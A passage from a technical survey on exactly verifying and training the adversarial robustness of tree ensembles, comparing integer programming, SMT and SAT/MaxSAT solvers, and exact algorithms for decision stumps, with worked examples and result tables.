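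The distances for the hardened model are therefore only upper bounds, since an unfinished search can overstate how far an input must move but can't understate it. By these distances, the hardened model was less robust than the ordinary boosted model in l1, l2 and l∞. That result is reliable, because a longer search could only have reduced the hardened model's distances. The hardened model also beat the previous best model in l0, the norm used to harden it, but this is less certain because a longer search might have found attacks that change fewer pixels.

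Size alone does not explain the failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a different training method to build another robust model for the same two digits, also with 1,000 trees of depth 6. The exact program took an average of 91.5 seconds per input on this model, but was unfinished after a day on the other. The 91.5 seconds is about four times the 23 seconds for their ordinary model of depth 4, and a full tree of depth 6 has about four times as many tests as one of depth 4.

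Even when the solver finishes, it is usually too slow to use during training. Chen, Wang and colleagues rule it out for training because it can take up to an hour to find one adversarial example. Kantchelian and colleagues trained their hardened model on more than 11 million evading images. Generating them exactly, at 23 seconds each, would have taken about eight years, so they used an approximate attack.

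### Asking whether, instead of how far

The robust test error depends only on the yes/no answer at a fixed ε. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore replaced minimising the distance with a feasibility check, which decides whether the constraints have any solution inside the ball. This made the computation about two orders of magnitude faster on average on their datasets.

The example tree shows two ways the solver can save time. At ε = 0.9, x1 cannot reach 1 and x2 cannot fall below 2.1, so all three predicate variables are fixed before the search starts. The output can only be −2, so the input is robust. In a large ensemble, a small ball likewise fixes every test whose threshold it doesn't reach and removes many leaves. At ε = 1.5, only p1 is still open. Setting it to 0 gives an evading input, and the solver can stop there without proving that no closer one exists.

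If the application needs r* itself, a binary search with ten questions narrows it to about a thousandth of the starting range. If each question takes a hundredth of the time of a full minimisation, all ten take a tenth, though questions about values close to r* may well take longer than average.

The feasibility version is fast on small models. For a robustly trained model of 88 trees of depth 4, Andriushchenko and Hein checked all 1,990 test images of 2s and 6s in 2.6 minutes, or less than a tenth of a second per image. But checking all 10,000 test images on their model for all ten digits, which had 37 boosting rounds and trees up to 30 levels deep, took 5.5 days, compared with seconds for the tree-by-tree bound. The exact check took about 48 seconds per image, which is acceptable for one prediction but too slow for comparing dozens of candidate models.

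### Why not just solve the relaxation?

The relaxed minimum never exceeds r*, so it is also a certified radius, and computing it needs no branching. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the relaxation with the exact program on nine datasets. The table gives the average l∞ radius and time per input for some of them, including HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features.

| Model | Exact radius | Relaxed radius | Exact time | Relaxed time |
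|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.009 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 23.0 s | 11.6 s |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 | 0.005 | 355 s | 154 s |
| All ten digits | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 332 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 50 min |
| HIGGS, robustly trained | 0.0084 | 0.00031 | 59 min | 54 min |

This is a poor bargain. On the ordinary HIGGS model, the relaxation took about three quarters of the exact time and proved an eighth of the radius. Across all nine ordinary models, it proved between 13% and 31% of the exact radius. The last two rows are worse still. Robust training tripled the true radius on HIGGS, but the relaxed radius went slightly down, so anyone who relied on it would have picked the wrong model. (The HIGGS averages cover only 50 inputs each because the runs took so long.)

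The times also suggest that branching was not the main reason for the slow runs on HIGGS. With 300 trees of depth 8, the program can have up to 76,800 leaf variables, and solving even one linear program of that size is slow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead propose merging small groups of trees, which gave much better bounds in about a second.

The relaxation is loose partly because of how the program describes tests on the same feature. *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023) shows that fractional solutions appear even for one tree when one test follows another on the same feature. In the example tree, leaf 2 requires x1 to be below 2 but not below 1, so z2 should be at most p2 − p1. The original constraints allow z2 = 2/7 even when p1 and p2 are equal and z2 should therefore be 0. Adding the missing constraint raises the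 relaxed distance from 4/7 to 2/3.

That is still below the true value of 1, and no better description of the tree would close the gap. One third of leaf 1 and two thirds of leaf 2 average to an output of zero, which satisfies the misclassification constraint at two thirds of the distance. The relaxation can always mix the original prediction with a wrong one, and it needs a smaller share of the wrong leaf when that leaf's value is further on the wrong side of zero. If leaf 2 had the value +10, one sixth would be enough.

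### Have newer programs moved the limit?

Mišić maximises an ensemble's output with an integer program that has the same tree constraints as the evasion program but no misclassification constraint. To solve larger cases, Mišić leaves some constraints out at first and adds them only when a candidate solution violates them. Biggs and Perakis compared several tighter programs with Mišić's, using a 30-minute limit and random forests with one to five features and about 2,900 leaves per tree.

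Their best program works with the feature values directly and describes a tree as a union of its leaf boxes. For a single tree, the program's relaxation has only whole-number corner points, so it needs no branching. With 8 trees, the program took 8.5 seconds on average, against 49 for Mišić's program. With 16 trees, it solved every case, while Mišić's left 42% unsolved. With 32 trees, it left 32% unsolved and Mišić's left 76%.

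On this test, the improvement allowed for about twice as many trees. The search covers the whole input space, which is harder than verifying a small ball, but the test used very few features. On real data about concrete and wine, the new program did best with few features and few trees, and Mišić's could be faster with more features. A tighter relaxation did not guarantee a faster solution. One of the new sets of constraints had a clearly tighter relaxation but took so much longer to solve that Biggs and Perakis left it out of the timing comparison.

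Cascioli and colleagues kept the original program but sped up the search by reusing information across inputs. They noticed that successful attacks on a given ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. Their method learns this set from the first few hundred inputs, fixes all the other features, removes the tree branches that become unreachable, and searches the smaller ensemble for at most one second. Any evading input this search finds also evades the full ensemble. If it finds nothing, the method runs the full search, so it misses no evading input that the full search would find.

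On boosted ensembles of 50 trees, the full search took between 7.7 minutes and 3.7 hours for 10,000 inputs, depending on the dataset, and the combined method was 1.6 to 5.5 times faster. The combined method saves time only on vulnerable inputs, because a robust input still needs the full search after the short one fails. Only about 8% of the inputs in these experiments needed the full search, so roughly nine in ten were vulnerable at the chosen ε. Most of the speedup would disappear on a model robust enough to be worth certifying. The combined method also tends to overstate the minimal distance, because the nearest evading input may change a feature that the short search held fixed.

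Both improvements reduce the time by a modest factor but don't change its growth rate. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues still found that MILP verification time rose exponentially with model size. At a fixed ε, their verification times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset.

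## How far do SMT solvers get?

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any input satisfies a given list of logical conditions, whereas integer programming treats verification as an optimisation problem. For tree ensembles, the "theory" is linear arithmetic on real numbers. The solver's answers are exact, but it often runs out of time on ensembles of ordinary size.

### Choose true or false, then check the arithmetic

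A formula for a tree ensemble contains comparisons such as "x1 < 0.4", joined by "and", "or" and "not". The solver first ignores the arithmetic and treats each comparison as a variable that is either true or false. It looks for values of these variables that make the whole formula true. An arithmetic routine then checks whether any real numbers satisfy those choices.

Suppose the solver has made both "x1 ≥ 0.6" and "x1 < 0.4" true. The routine rejects this, and the solver adds a condition to the formula that the two comparisons can't both be true. It will never try that pair again, whatever values the other letters have, so one conflict can rule out a huge number of combinations.

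The search ends when a choice passes the arithmetic check, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or when no choices remain, in which case it is unsatisfiable. With linear comparisons the search always ends, but in the worst case the number of choices doubles with every extra comparison.

### From one leaf to a whole classifier

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduces VeriGB, a tool that converts a boosted ensemble into an SMT formula in four steps and passes it to the solver Z3. The paper presents VeriGB as the first method for proving such models robust, although the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues could already do so.

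1. A leaf becomes the conditions on its path, joined by "and", plus an equation that sets the tree's output w to the leaf's value. In the four-leaf tree used above for integer programming, leaf 2 becomes "x1 < 2 and not x1 < 1 and w = 1".
2. A tree becomes its leaves joined by "or". Leaf boxes don't overlap, so exactly one of the leaves can be true.
3. A boosted sum becomes its trees joined by "and", plus the equation out = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T.
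4. A classifier with several classes has one sum for each class, plus a condition that makes the prediction the class with the largest sum.

The last part of VeriGB's formula is the negated robustness property, which states that some x′ in the ball around the input x gets a different class from x. If the formula is unsatisfiable, x is robust. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns values for x′ that form an adversarial example.

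For the three stumps with the input x1 = x2 = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the formula joins these conditions with "and":

- (x1 ≥ 0.6 and a = −1) or (x1 < 0.6 and a = 1)
- (x1 < 0.4 and b = −1) or (x1 ≥ 0.4 and b = 1)
- (x2 ≥ 0.9 and c = −0.5) or (x2 < 0.9 and c = 0.5)
- out = a + b + c
- 0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7 and 0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7
- out ≤ 0

Since x2 is at most 0.7, c must be 0.5. The output can then be zero or less only if a and b are both −1. That requires x1 to be both at least 0.6 and below 0.4, which the arithmetic routine rejects. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the input is robust.

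At ε = 0.4 both features range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the solver can return x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.9, where the output is −1 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. (Einziger and colleagues define robustness in terms of changes smaller than ε, but their formula also allows changes of exactly ε. For this input at ε = 0.4, the two versions give opposite answers.)

If a feature takes only whole numbers, such as the grey level of a pixel, VeriGB restricts its value in x′ to whole numbers. The tool also handles regressors, which predict a number instead of a class. For these, it checks whether the output changes by no more than a chosen amount δ.

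### Removing leaves and separating the rival classes

VeriGB shortens the search by deleting every leaf that the ball cannot reach before it calls the solver. Under the l∞ norm, it only has to compare each threshold on a leaf's path with the range of its feature, which it does while building the formula. Under l1, it adds up the changes that the path requires and deletes the leaf if the total exceeds ε. These deletions cannot change the answer. In the stump example, VeriGB deletes the leaf "x2 ≥ 0.9", so four combinations remain, one of them empty.

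The other speed-up is to check each competing class separately. An image of a 3 is robust if no change within the ball makes another digit's score exceed the score for 3, so VeriGB runs nine checks in parallel, one for each other digit. If one thread finds an adversarial example, the image is not robust and that thread stops the others. Proving robustness requires all nine checks to finish, so one hard check can leave the image undecided.

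### Where VeriGB runs out of time

Einziger and colleagues ran their tests on a virtual machine with 36 cores and a time limit of ten minutes per input. For handwritten digits, they trained models with scikit-learn and picked 200 images from the training set, 20 of each digit. The pixels range from 0 to 255, and ε was 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. They checked only whether the prediction stayed the same, not whether it was correct.

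These are the results for ε = 1.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 0% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 50 | 92.4% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8% | 39.5% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 6% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 41.5% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 0% | 60.5% |
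| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 8.5% | 38.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 60% | 25% |

Timeouts depend on the combination of tree depth and number of trees. With 20 trees there were none, even at depth 10. With 100 trees, the solver timed out on one image in 200 at depth 3 and left most images undecided at depth 10. Timeout rates changed little with the larger balls, ε = 3 and ε = 5. With 100 trees, they were still 0.5% at depth 3, and rose to about 44% at depth 8 and 62.5% at depth 10.

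The share of images that VeriGB proved robust is a lower bound on the true share, because undecided images may also be robust. For the last model in the table, the true share is between 15% and 75%, so this model could be more or less robust than the one with 100 trees of depth 3, whose share is between 39.5% and 40%.

The results at larger ε show the same effect. For 50 trees of depth 8, VeriGB proved 40% of the images robust at ε = 3 and 42.5% at ε = 5. Any image that is robust at ε = 5 is also robust at ε = 3, so if both runs used the same images, at least 42.5% were robust at ε = 3 and the solver failed to prove some of them.

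Timeouts seem to affect proofs more than attacks. Going from 50 to 100 trees at depth 10 reduced proofs of robustness from 53% to 15% of cases, and adversarial examples from 38.5% to 25%. This is expected, since an attack can stop at the first failure it finds. An SMT solver that stops early returns no partial result, whereas an unfinished integer program still gives a lower bound on r*.

Traffic signs were easier to verify. On 860 colour photographs, 20 from each of 43 classes in the training set, only about 1% of the checks timed out, even for large models. VeriGB proved between 78% and 88% of these images robust and found adversarial examples for 10% to 22%. Each photograph has 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for a digit, so having more features does not by itself make the search longer.

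For house prices, the solver checked whether changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet each could move the predicted price by more than $100,000. On 200 houses, it never timed out for regressors with fewer than 500 trees, and it timed out in 16% of cases for those with 500. Regressors are probably easier to verify because they have only one sum and no competing classes.

### Are shallow trees more robust, or just easier to check?

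In the digit table, models with deeper trees often look more robust when the number of trees is fixed, but they are also more accurate. Einziger and colleagues therefore compared models with nearly the same accuracy, using fewer trees when the trees were deeper. The ball again has radius ε = 1.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 95.6% | 53% | 3% |
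| 5 | 65 | 95.7% | 52% | 1% |
| 7 | 40 | 95.8% | 52% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 95.8% | 27.5% | 0% |

Timeouts can't explain this pattern, since the deepest models had none. Robustness shows no real difference between depths 4 and 7, but drops at depths 10 and 20. Those models also have the fewest trees, so we can't tell from this comparison whether depth or the number of trees is responsible. Robustness in the house-price models fell as the trees got deeper, which suggests that depth matters, but it also fell as the number of trees grew. The practical advice is still fairly safe, because among digit models of equal accuracy, the shallow ones were at least as robust and had few timeouts despite having more trees.

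A model's confidence was a poor guide to its robustness. One model correctly classified an image of a 1 with 95% confidence, but classified it as a 7 with 90% confidence after changes of at most three grey levels per pixel.

### Dividing the problem before solving it

*Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) also uses an SMT solver but does more of the computation outside it. Its formula for a tree is shorter than VeriGB's, which repeats the root test for every leaf. The shorter formula nests the conditions, so either the test is true and the left subtree's formula holds, or the test is false and the right subtree's formula holds. For a full tree of depth 8, listing all the paths takes 256 × 8 = 2,048 comparisons, and nesting takes 255 × 2 = 510.

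Their method then repeats three steps.

1. It prunes every branch that contradicts the question.
2. It runs the solver with a time limit.
3. If the time runs out, it cuts the input space in two and starts again on each half. It makes the cut at a threshold from the ensemble, choosing the one that makes the most leaves unreachable, counted over both halves.

The stump example shows why cutting helps. At ε = 0.2, the worst reachable leaves add up to −1.5, although no single input reaches them all. Cutting the ball at x1 = 0.6 leaves only one reachable leaf per stump in the upper half, where the output is 0.5. In the lower half, stump A can only give +1, so the worst leaves add up to 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Addition is enough to show that both halves are positive, so no search for contradictions is needed.

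The two halves are independent problems, so a cluster of computers can solve them at the same time. If the user stops the method early, the finished parts remain proved, so any adversarial example must lie in an unfinished part of the ball.

Devos and colleagues tested the method on a boosted digit model of 50 trees with a test error of 2.66%. For each of 250 images and each of the nine wrong labels, they checked whether changing every pixel by less than 10 grey levels could produce that label, making 2,250 checks in all. Whenever no adversarial example existed, their method proved it. The bound of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which merges small groups of trees, failed to do so in 5.7% of the cases. The exact method therefore proves only slightly more than a bound that takes much less computation, but it also returns an adversarial image when there is one.

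Most of the speed on the digits came from pruning, which removed on average 80% of the ensemble's about 5,000 leaves. The solver then finished without any cuts. Cutting mattered when Devos and colleagues tested a model that predicts a video's views from the words in its title and description. They asked whether adding one word could change the prediction a hundredfold. That question fixes only a few of the words, so pruning removes less. On 50 such tasks, only pruning and cutting together eliminated all the timeouts.

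Some questions remained too hard even for a small model. In a test on a 30-tree model that predicts income, the solver searched for two people who differ only in sex and get opposite predictions, each with probability at least p. It found such pairs easily up to p = 0.8 and proved that none exist above 0.85, but between those values it did not finish within 20 minutes. The hardest questions were those near the point where the answer switches, which suggests that robustness is hardest to check when ε is close to r*. A binary search for r* approaches those values.

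### Can pure logic replace the arithmetic?

The tests in a tree are already true/false statements, and most of the arithmetic in the formula comes from adding up the trees' outputs. Several researchers have therefore tried SAT solvers, which handle pure logic and have no arithmetic routine, mainly to explain predictions. An explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction regardless of the other features. Finding one requires many checks, each of which verifies the prediction over a box where some features are fixed and the rest vary freely. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used an SMT formula much like VeriGB's for such explanations.

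Pure logic works well for a random forest that counts votes. Each tree gets a true/false variable for its vote. In a two-class forest of 100 trees, the prediction changes when 50 or 51 trees vote for the other class, depending on how the forest breaks ties, and a condition such as "at least 51 of these 100 are true" has compact encodings in logic. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to robustness in the l0 norm. It adds a second count, which requires at least m − δ of the m features to keep their original interval, where δ is the number of features the attacker may change.

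Izza and colleagues tested their encoding on forests of 100 trees, using a laptop with two cores. On a dataset about the biodegradation of chemicals, with 41 features and trees of depth 5, the formula had 11,007 variables and 23,842 clauses, and the robustness check took 0.28 seconds. Checks on thyroid, appendicitis and banknote data took between 0.09 and 0.28 seconds. These times are far shorter than VeriGB's, but the problems are easier. They have at most 41 features instead of 784, the trees are shallower than those VeriGB could not handle, and the solver only has to count votes. Izza and colleagues note that part of their encoding grows exponentially with depth, which they consider harmless for trees of depth 3 to 8.

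Boosted trees are harder to encode in pure logic because their leaves have arbitrary real values. Comparing class scores then requires a condition on a weighted sum of true/false variables, called a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which can take a great many clauses to write. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues) avoids this constraint by using a MaxSAT solver, which takes compulsory clauses and weighted ones, and maximises the total weight of the weighted clauses that hold. The compulsory clauses encode the tree structure and the leaf values become the weights, so the solver maximises a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score. If the maximum is negative, that rival can't win. Each rival class needs its own run.

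For the three stumps at ε = 0.2, the solver maximises −(a + b + c), and the maximum is −0.5. Reversing the sign gives the worst margin, 0.5, so a finished run provides that margin as well as a yes or no. In practice, Izza and colleagues often stop the solver sooner, once its bounds show whether the maximum is negative.

Ignatiev and colleagues report that the MaxSAT method matches or beats earlier exact methods at finding explanations. But Hao Hu and two of the same researchers, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, write in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous, and they turn to a simpler kind of model instead. The explanation tests by Izza and colleagues also don't show how MaxSAT would do on VeriGB's digit models, since their boosted ensembles had 50 trees per class, of depth at most 3 or 4, and no more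 than 64 features.

### What the generality is worth

Integer programs also give exact answers and adversarial examples, so neither is a reason to choose SMT over them. It is hard to say which is faster. Izza and colleagues found Z3 much faster than CPLEX, an integer-programming solver, when both worked on their older SMT encoding for explanations. But Andriushchenko and Hein's feasibility check averaged under a minute per image on their much deeper ten-digit model, while VeriGB left many images undecided after ten minutes at depth 8. The models, training methods and perturbation balls all differed.

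The clearer advantage of SMT is that the user can state almost any property directly. In place of the usual ball, Devos and colleagues let each pixel of a digit image change by less than 75 grey levels and kept the total change below 3,000. They also required the model to give the wrong label a probability of at least 99% and the original label at most 1%. The solver finished every question in 10 to 45 seconds. The merging bound could not express the limit on the total or the confidence requirement. In 36.3% of the questions, the solver proved that no such image exists while the merging bound was inconclusive.

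Engineers can use the same freedom to check a model against what they know about the world. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied a boosted model of 100 trees of depth 5 that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One rule was that the model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Z3 found a violation at 5.001 metres within a second. The rule covers all inputs rather than a small ball around one input, but the model has only four features, which limits the number of regions.

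A rule that compares two inputs takes longer to verify. To check that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, the formula needs two copies of the ensemble. The proof took 480 seconds on a version of the model trained to satisfy this rule. Kumar then checked each tree separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. If some trees fail the check, the result is inconclusive, because the sum may still satisfy the rule.

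Kumar's work also shows how the formula can differ from the model it represents. The boosting library XGBoost rounds thresholds to 32-bit numbers, while Z3 calculates exactly. If the formula uses slightly different thresholds, an input near the edge of a leaf box can go left in the model and right in the formula, and the proof may not hold for the real model. Leaving out the constant that XGBoost adds to every score is worse, because it shifts all the outputs. Kumar rounded the thresholds and inputs to match XGBoost, and ran every counterexample through the real model. That test catches false alarms but not false proofs, which produce no counterexample to run, so the encoding itself has to be right.

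## Why can boosted stumps be verified and trained exactly?

Andriushchenko and Hein showed how to compute the exact worst margin of an ensemble of T decision stumps under the l∞ norm in O(T log T) time, by sorting the thresholds and adding up their effects. This avoids the search through combinations of leaves that integer programs and SMT solvers perform. It is also fast enough to run inside training, so a boosting algorithm can minimise the exact robust loss.

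### A separate problem for each feature

Each stump reads one feature. If we group the stumps by feature, the ensemble becomes a sum of functions of one variable,

F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

where g_k adds up all the stumps that split on feature k. Each g_k is a step function that changes only at thresholds.

Because features move independently in the l∞ ball, an attacker can pick the worst value of each one separately. The worst margin is

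G(x, y) = Σ_k min y·g_k(x_k + δ_k), where each minimum is over |δ_k| ≤ ε.

The algorithm finds the minimum for feature k in one pass:

1. It starts at the lower end of the interval, x_k − ε, and computes y·g_k there.
2. It sorts the thresholds that lie inside the interval.
3. It moves up from one threshold to the next. At each one a stump switches leaves, so the total changes by a known amount.
4. It keeps the smallest total.

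Sorting is the slowest part, and it accounts for the log T in the running time.

In the three-stump example, stumps A and B both read x1, and C reads x2. With ε = 0.2, x1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.3, A gives +1 and B gives −1, so their sum is 0. At the threshold 0.4, B switches to +1 and the sum rises to 2. At 0.6, A switches to −1 and the sum returns to 0. The minimum of A + B is therefore 0. Stump C gives 0.5 throughout its interval, so the worst margin is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, as before. Taking each stump's own worst leaf gave −1.5 because it allowed A and B to use different values of x1, while grouping the stumps by feature makes them share one value.

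An ensemble with ten thresholds on each of twenty features divides the input space into 11²⁰ regions. If all its trees are stumps, 20 × 11 = 220 function values are enough to find the worst margin over the whole space.

The method fails for a tree that tests x1 and then x2, because the tree's output depends on both features together and can't be assigned to a single g_k. Verification also becomes NP-hard at depth two.

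The same calculation gives r*. As ε grows, the worst margin can change only when the ball reaches another threshold, so it takes at most T + 1 values. Andriushchenko and Hein sort the distances from the input to the thresholds and compute the worst margin at each one, stopping when the prediction changes. In the example, the margin is 0.5 at distance 0.1 and −0.5 at distance 0.4, so r* = 0.4. The procedure also returns the feature values that produce the minimum, which form a closest adversarial example. Its worst-case running time is O(T² log T). A binary search over the sorted distances would need to compute the worst margin only about log T times.

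### Training on the exact worst case

Boosting adds one stump at a time and leaves the earlier ones fixed. Suppose the new stump splits feature j at threshold b, and outputs w_l below b and w_l + w_r at or above b. For a training example (x, y), the other features contribute the same worst-case values as before, with sum C. On feature j, the old stumps and the new one depend on the same value, so the algorithm has to minimise their sum.

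It does this by splitting the feature's interval at b. Let h_l be the smallest contribution of the old stumps on feature j below b, and h_r the smallest from b upwards. The new worst margin is

C + y·w_l + min(h_l, h_r + y·w_r).

If the whole interval lies on one side of b, only that side's term counts.

For instance, suppose the ensemble contains only stump A, the input has x1 = 0.5 and label +1, and ε = 0.2. The worst margin is −1, at x1 ≥ 0.6. Now add a stump with the same threshold that gives −0.5 on the left and +0.5 on the right. The sum becomes 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right, so the worst margin rises to −0.5 and the exponential loss falls from 2.72 to 1.65. A stump-wise bound, which is the tree-by-tree bound applied to stumps, would add the separate minima of −1 and −0.5 to get −1.5, so training on it would reject the new stump even though it makes the model more robust.

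For a fixed threshold, finding the best leaf values is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. Both terms inside the minimum are linear in w_l and w_r, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Applying a decreasing convex loss to a concave function gives a convex function, and the sum of these losses over all examples is also convex.

Andriushchenko and Hein therefore optimise one leaf value at a time until neither changes. With the exponential loss and w_r fixed, the best w_l has a formula,

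w_l = ½ ln(P/N),

where P is the total robust loss of the examples labelled +1, computed without w_l, and N is the same total for those labelled −1. Ordinary boosting uses this formula with ordinary losses. If every example on one side of a threshold has the same label, the best leaf value is infinite, so they cap leaf values at 1 in size. They found that the cap also reduced overfitting.

The algorithm then repeats this for two thresholds per training example, one just below x_j − ε and one just above x_j + ε. Each puts the example's whole interval on one side. With n examples there are up to 2n thresholds, and each requires computing the worst margin for all n examples, so one feature takes O(n²T log T) time. The algorithm goes through every feature before choosing a stump. The quadratic time is a worst case, since a pixel with 256 grey levels gives at most 512 thresholds, however many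 images there are.

"Exact" refers to the loss at each step. The finished ensemble may not be the best set of T stumps, because boosting never revises earlier stumps.

### How well exact training worked

Andriushchenko and Hein tested boosted stumps on eight two-class datasets with features scaled to the range 0 to 1. The table gives error rates in percent for seven of them. The last column is for models trained on the stump-wise bound, and all the robust test errors are exact.

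| Dataset | ε | Normal: test error | Normal: robust error | Exact: test error | Exact: robust error | Bound: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 | 98.5 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 | 54.5 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 0.025 | 4.7 | 42.8 | 11.2 | 22.6 | 22.4 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 99.9 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4 | 100 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
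| Signs: 100 km/h and roadworks | 8/255 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Signs: 30 and 70 km/h | 8/255 | 11.3 | 53.7 | 12.9 | 27.6 | 26.9 |

An attacker could flip almost every prediction of the normally trained digit model, but fewer than one in ten after exact training. Exact training also raised the test error on unchanged inputs slightly for the digits and more than doubled it for cod-rna.

Training on the bound did about as well as exact training and took roughly a quarter of the time on average. The diabetes test set has 154 people, for example, so the gap between 31.8% and 33.1% is only two people. Exact training had a clearer advantage on the roadworks signs, where the gap is about 30 of 1,380 images.

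The bound can mislead training, as with stump A, but this seems to have done little harm. The bound is loose only when stumps on the same feature reach their worst leaves at different values of that feature within the ball. Training on the bound discourages such stumps because it counts each stump's worst leaf. For models trained this way, the bound on the robust test error equalled the exact value on all seven datasets in the table. On the eighth dataset, the digits 1 and 5, the bound was 3.7% and the exact value 3.3%.

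Andriushchenko and Hein also trained stumps on a mixture of original examples and examples changed by a random-search attack. This gave a higher robust test error than exact training on all eight datasets, and the error on the digits was 22.5%. An attack gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, so reducing that bound does not guarantee that the loss itself falls.

The exact algorithm was much faster than the integer program at verification. For the 271,617 test inputs of cod-rna and a model of 16 stumps, the exact algorithm took 69 milliseconds and the integer program took 6.5 minutes. For the digits, the times were 48 milliseconds and 14.5 seconds. The integer program could therefore verify finished stump models of this size. The extra speed matters mostly in training, which requires computing the worst margin of every example repeatedly.

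### The l1 and l2 norms create a shared budget

The argument depends on features moving independently. Under an lp norm with a finite p above zero, such as l1 or l2, the changes must satisfy

|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p ≤ ε^p.

A larger change to one feature leaves less for the others, so the attacker has to decide which thresholds are worth crossing.

Suppose three features start at 0 and the margin is 9. Crossing the threshold at 0.6 on the first feature lowers the margin by 7, and crossing the threshold at 0.5 on the second or third lowers it by 5. In the l1 norm with ε = 1, an attacker who starts with the biggest reduction, which is also the biggest per unit of change, crosses the first threshold and has 0.4 left. That is too little to cross another, so the margin stays at 2. Crossing the other two instead uses exactly 1 and brings the margin to −1. Under l∞ the attacker would not have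 to choose, since ε = 0.6 is enough to cross all three.

This is the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the question is whether some set of items with total weight at most C has total value at least D. It is NP-complete. Wang and colleagues turn any knapsack problem with T items into a stump ensemble with T features:

1. Item i, with weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, becomes a stump on its own feature, with its threshold at distance wᵢ^(1/p) above the input.
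2. The stump gives D/T below the threshold and D/T − vᵢ from the threshold upwards.
3. The ball has radius ε = C^(1/p).

Crossing threshold i uses wᵢ of the budget C and lowers the sum by vᵢ. The sum starts at D, so the attacker can bring it to zero or below exactly when some set of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D. Finding an adversarial example for stumps is therefore NP-complete for every finite p above zero.

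Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, that exact verification of boosted trees whose thresholds are far apart takes polynomial time under l∞ but is NP-hard under norms such as l1 and l2.

### Why l0 stays easy

The l0 norm also gives the attacker a budget, but it limits only the number of features changed, regardless of how far each one moves. The best attack therefore changes the features that can reduce the margin most. Wang and colleagues compute the largest possible drop in the margin for each feature, sort the drops, and subtract the largest ones, up to the number of features the attacker may change. This takes O(T + d log d) time and is exact.

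In the three-stump example, changing x1 can lower the margin by 2 and changing x2 can lower it by 1. The margin starts at 2.5, so changing x1 alone can lower it only to 0.5, while changing both can lower it to −0.5. The minimal l0 distance is therefore 2, as before.

Wang and colleagues applied this check to models of 20 stumps that they had trained for l∞ robustness. Changing one pixel could cause an error on 26.4% of the images of 2s and 6s, and on 4.5% of the images of 1s and 5s. On the breast cancer data, changing one feature could cause an error on 95.6% of the examples, although the same kind of model had a robust test error of only about 11% under l∞. With so few features, an unlimited change to one does far more damage than a limited change to all of them, so a guarantee under l∞ is a poor substitute for one under l0.

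### Rounding the budget

Knapsack is hard only when the numbers need many digits. If all weights are small whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it quickly by building the answer from a table of solutions to smaller problems. Wang and colleagues adapt this method to lp verification by dividing the attacker's budget into P equal steps.

Consider the l1 case. Let D(a, j) be a lower bound on the margin that an attacker can reach by spending a steps on the first j features. Let C(b, j+1) be the lowest contribution of the next feature when it moves by at most b steps. The program fills the table with the rule

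D(a, j+1) = min over b of [D(a − b + 1, j) + C(b, j+1)].

The "+ 1" keeps the method sound. A change that rounds up to b steps may have used only slightly more than b − 1, leaving almost a − b + 1 steps for the other features. The program gives the attacker slightly too much budget, so it never certifies a vulnerable input as robust.

The program can, however, fail to prove that a robust input is robust. In the three-stump example, a successful l1 attack has to move x1 by 0.1 and x2 by 0.4, or 0.5 in total, so the input is robust at ε = 0.45. With steps of 0.2, the budget rounds up to 0.6, which is enough for both moves, and the program returns a margin of −0.5. With steps of 0.01, the budget rounds up to 0.46, which is still less than 0.5 even with the extra step, so the program finds a margin of 0.5 and proves the input robust.

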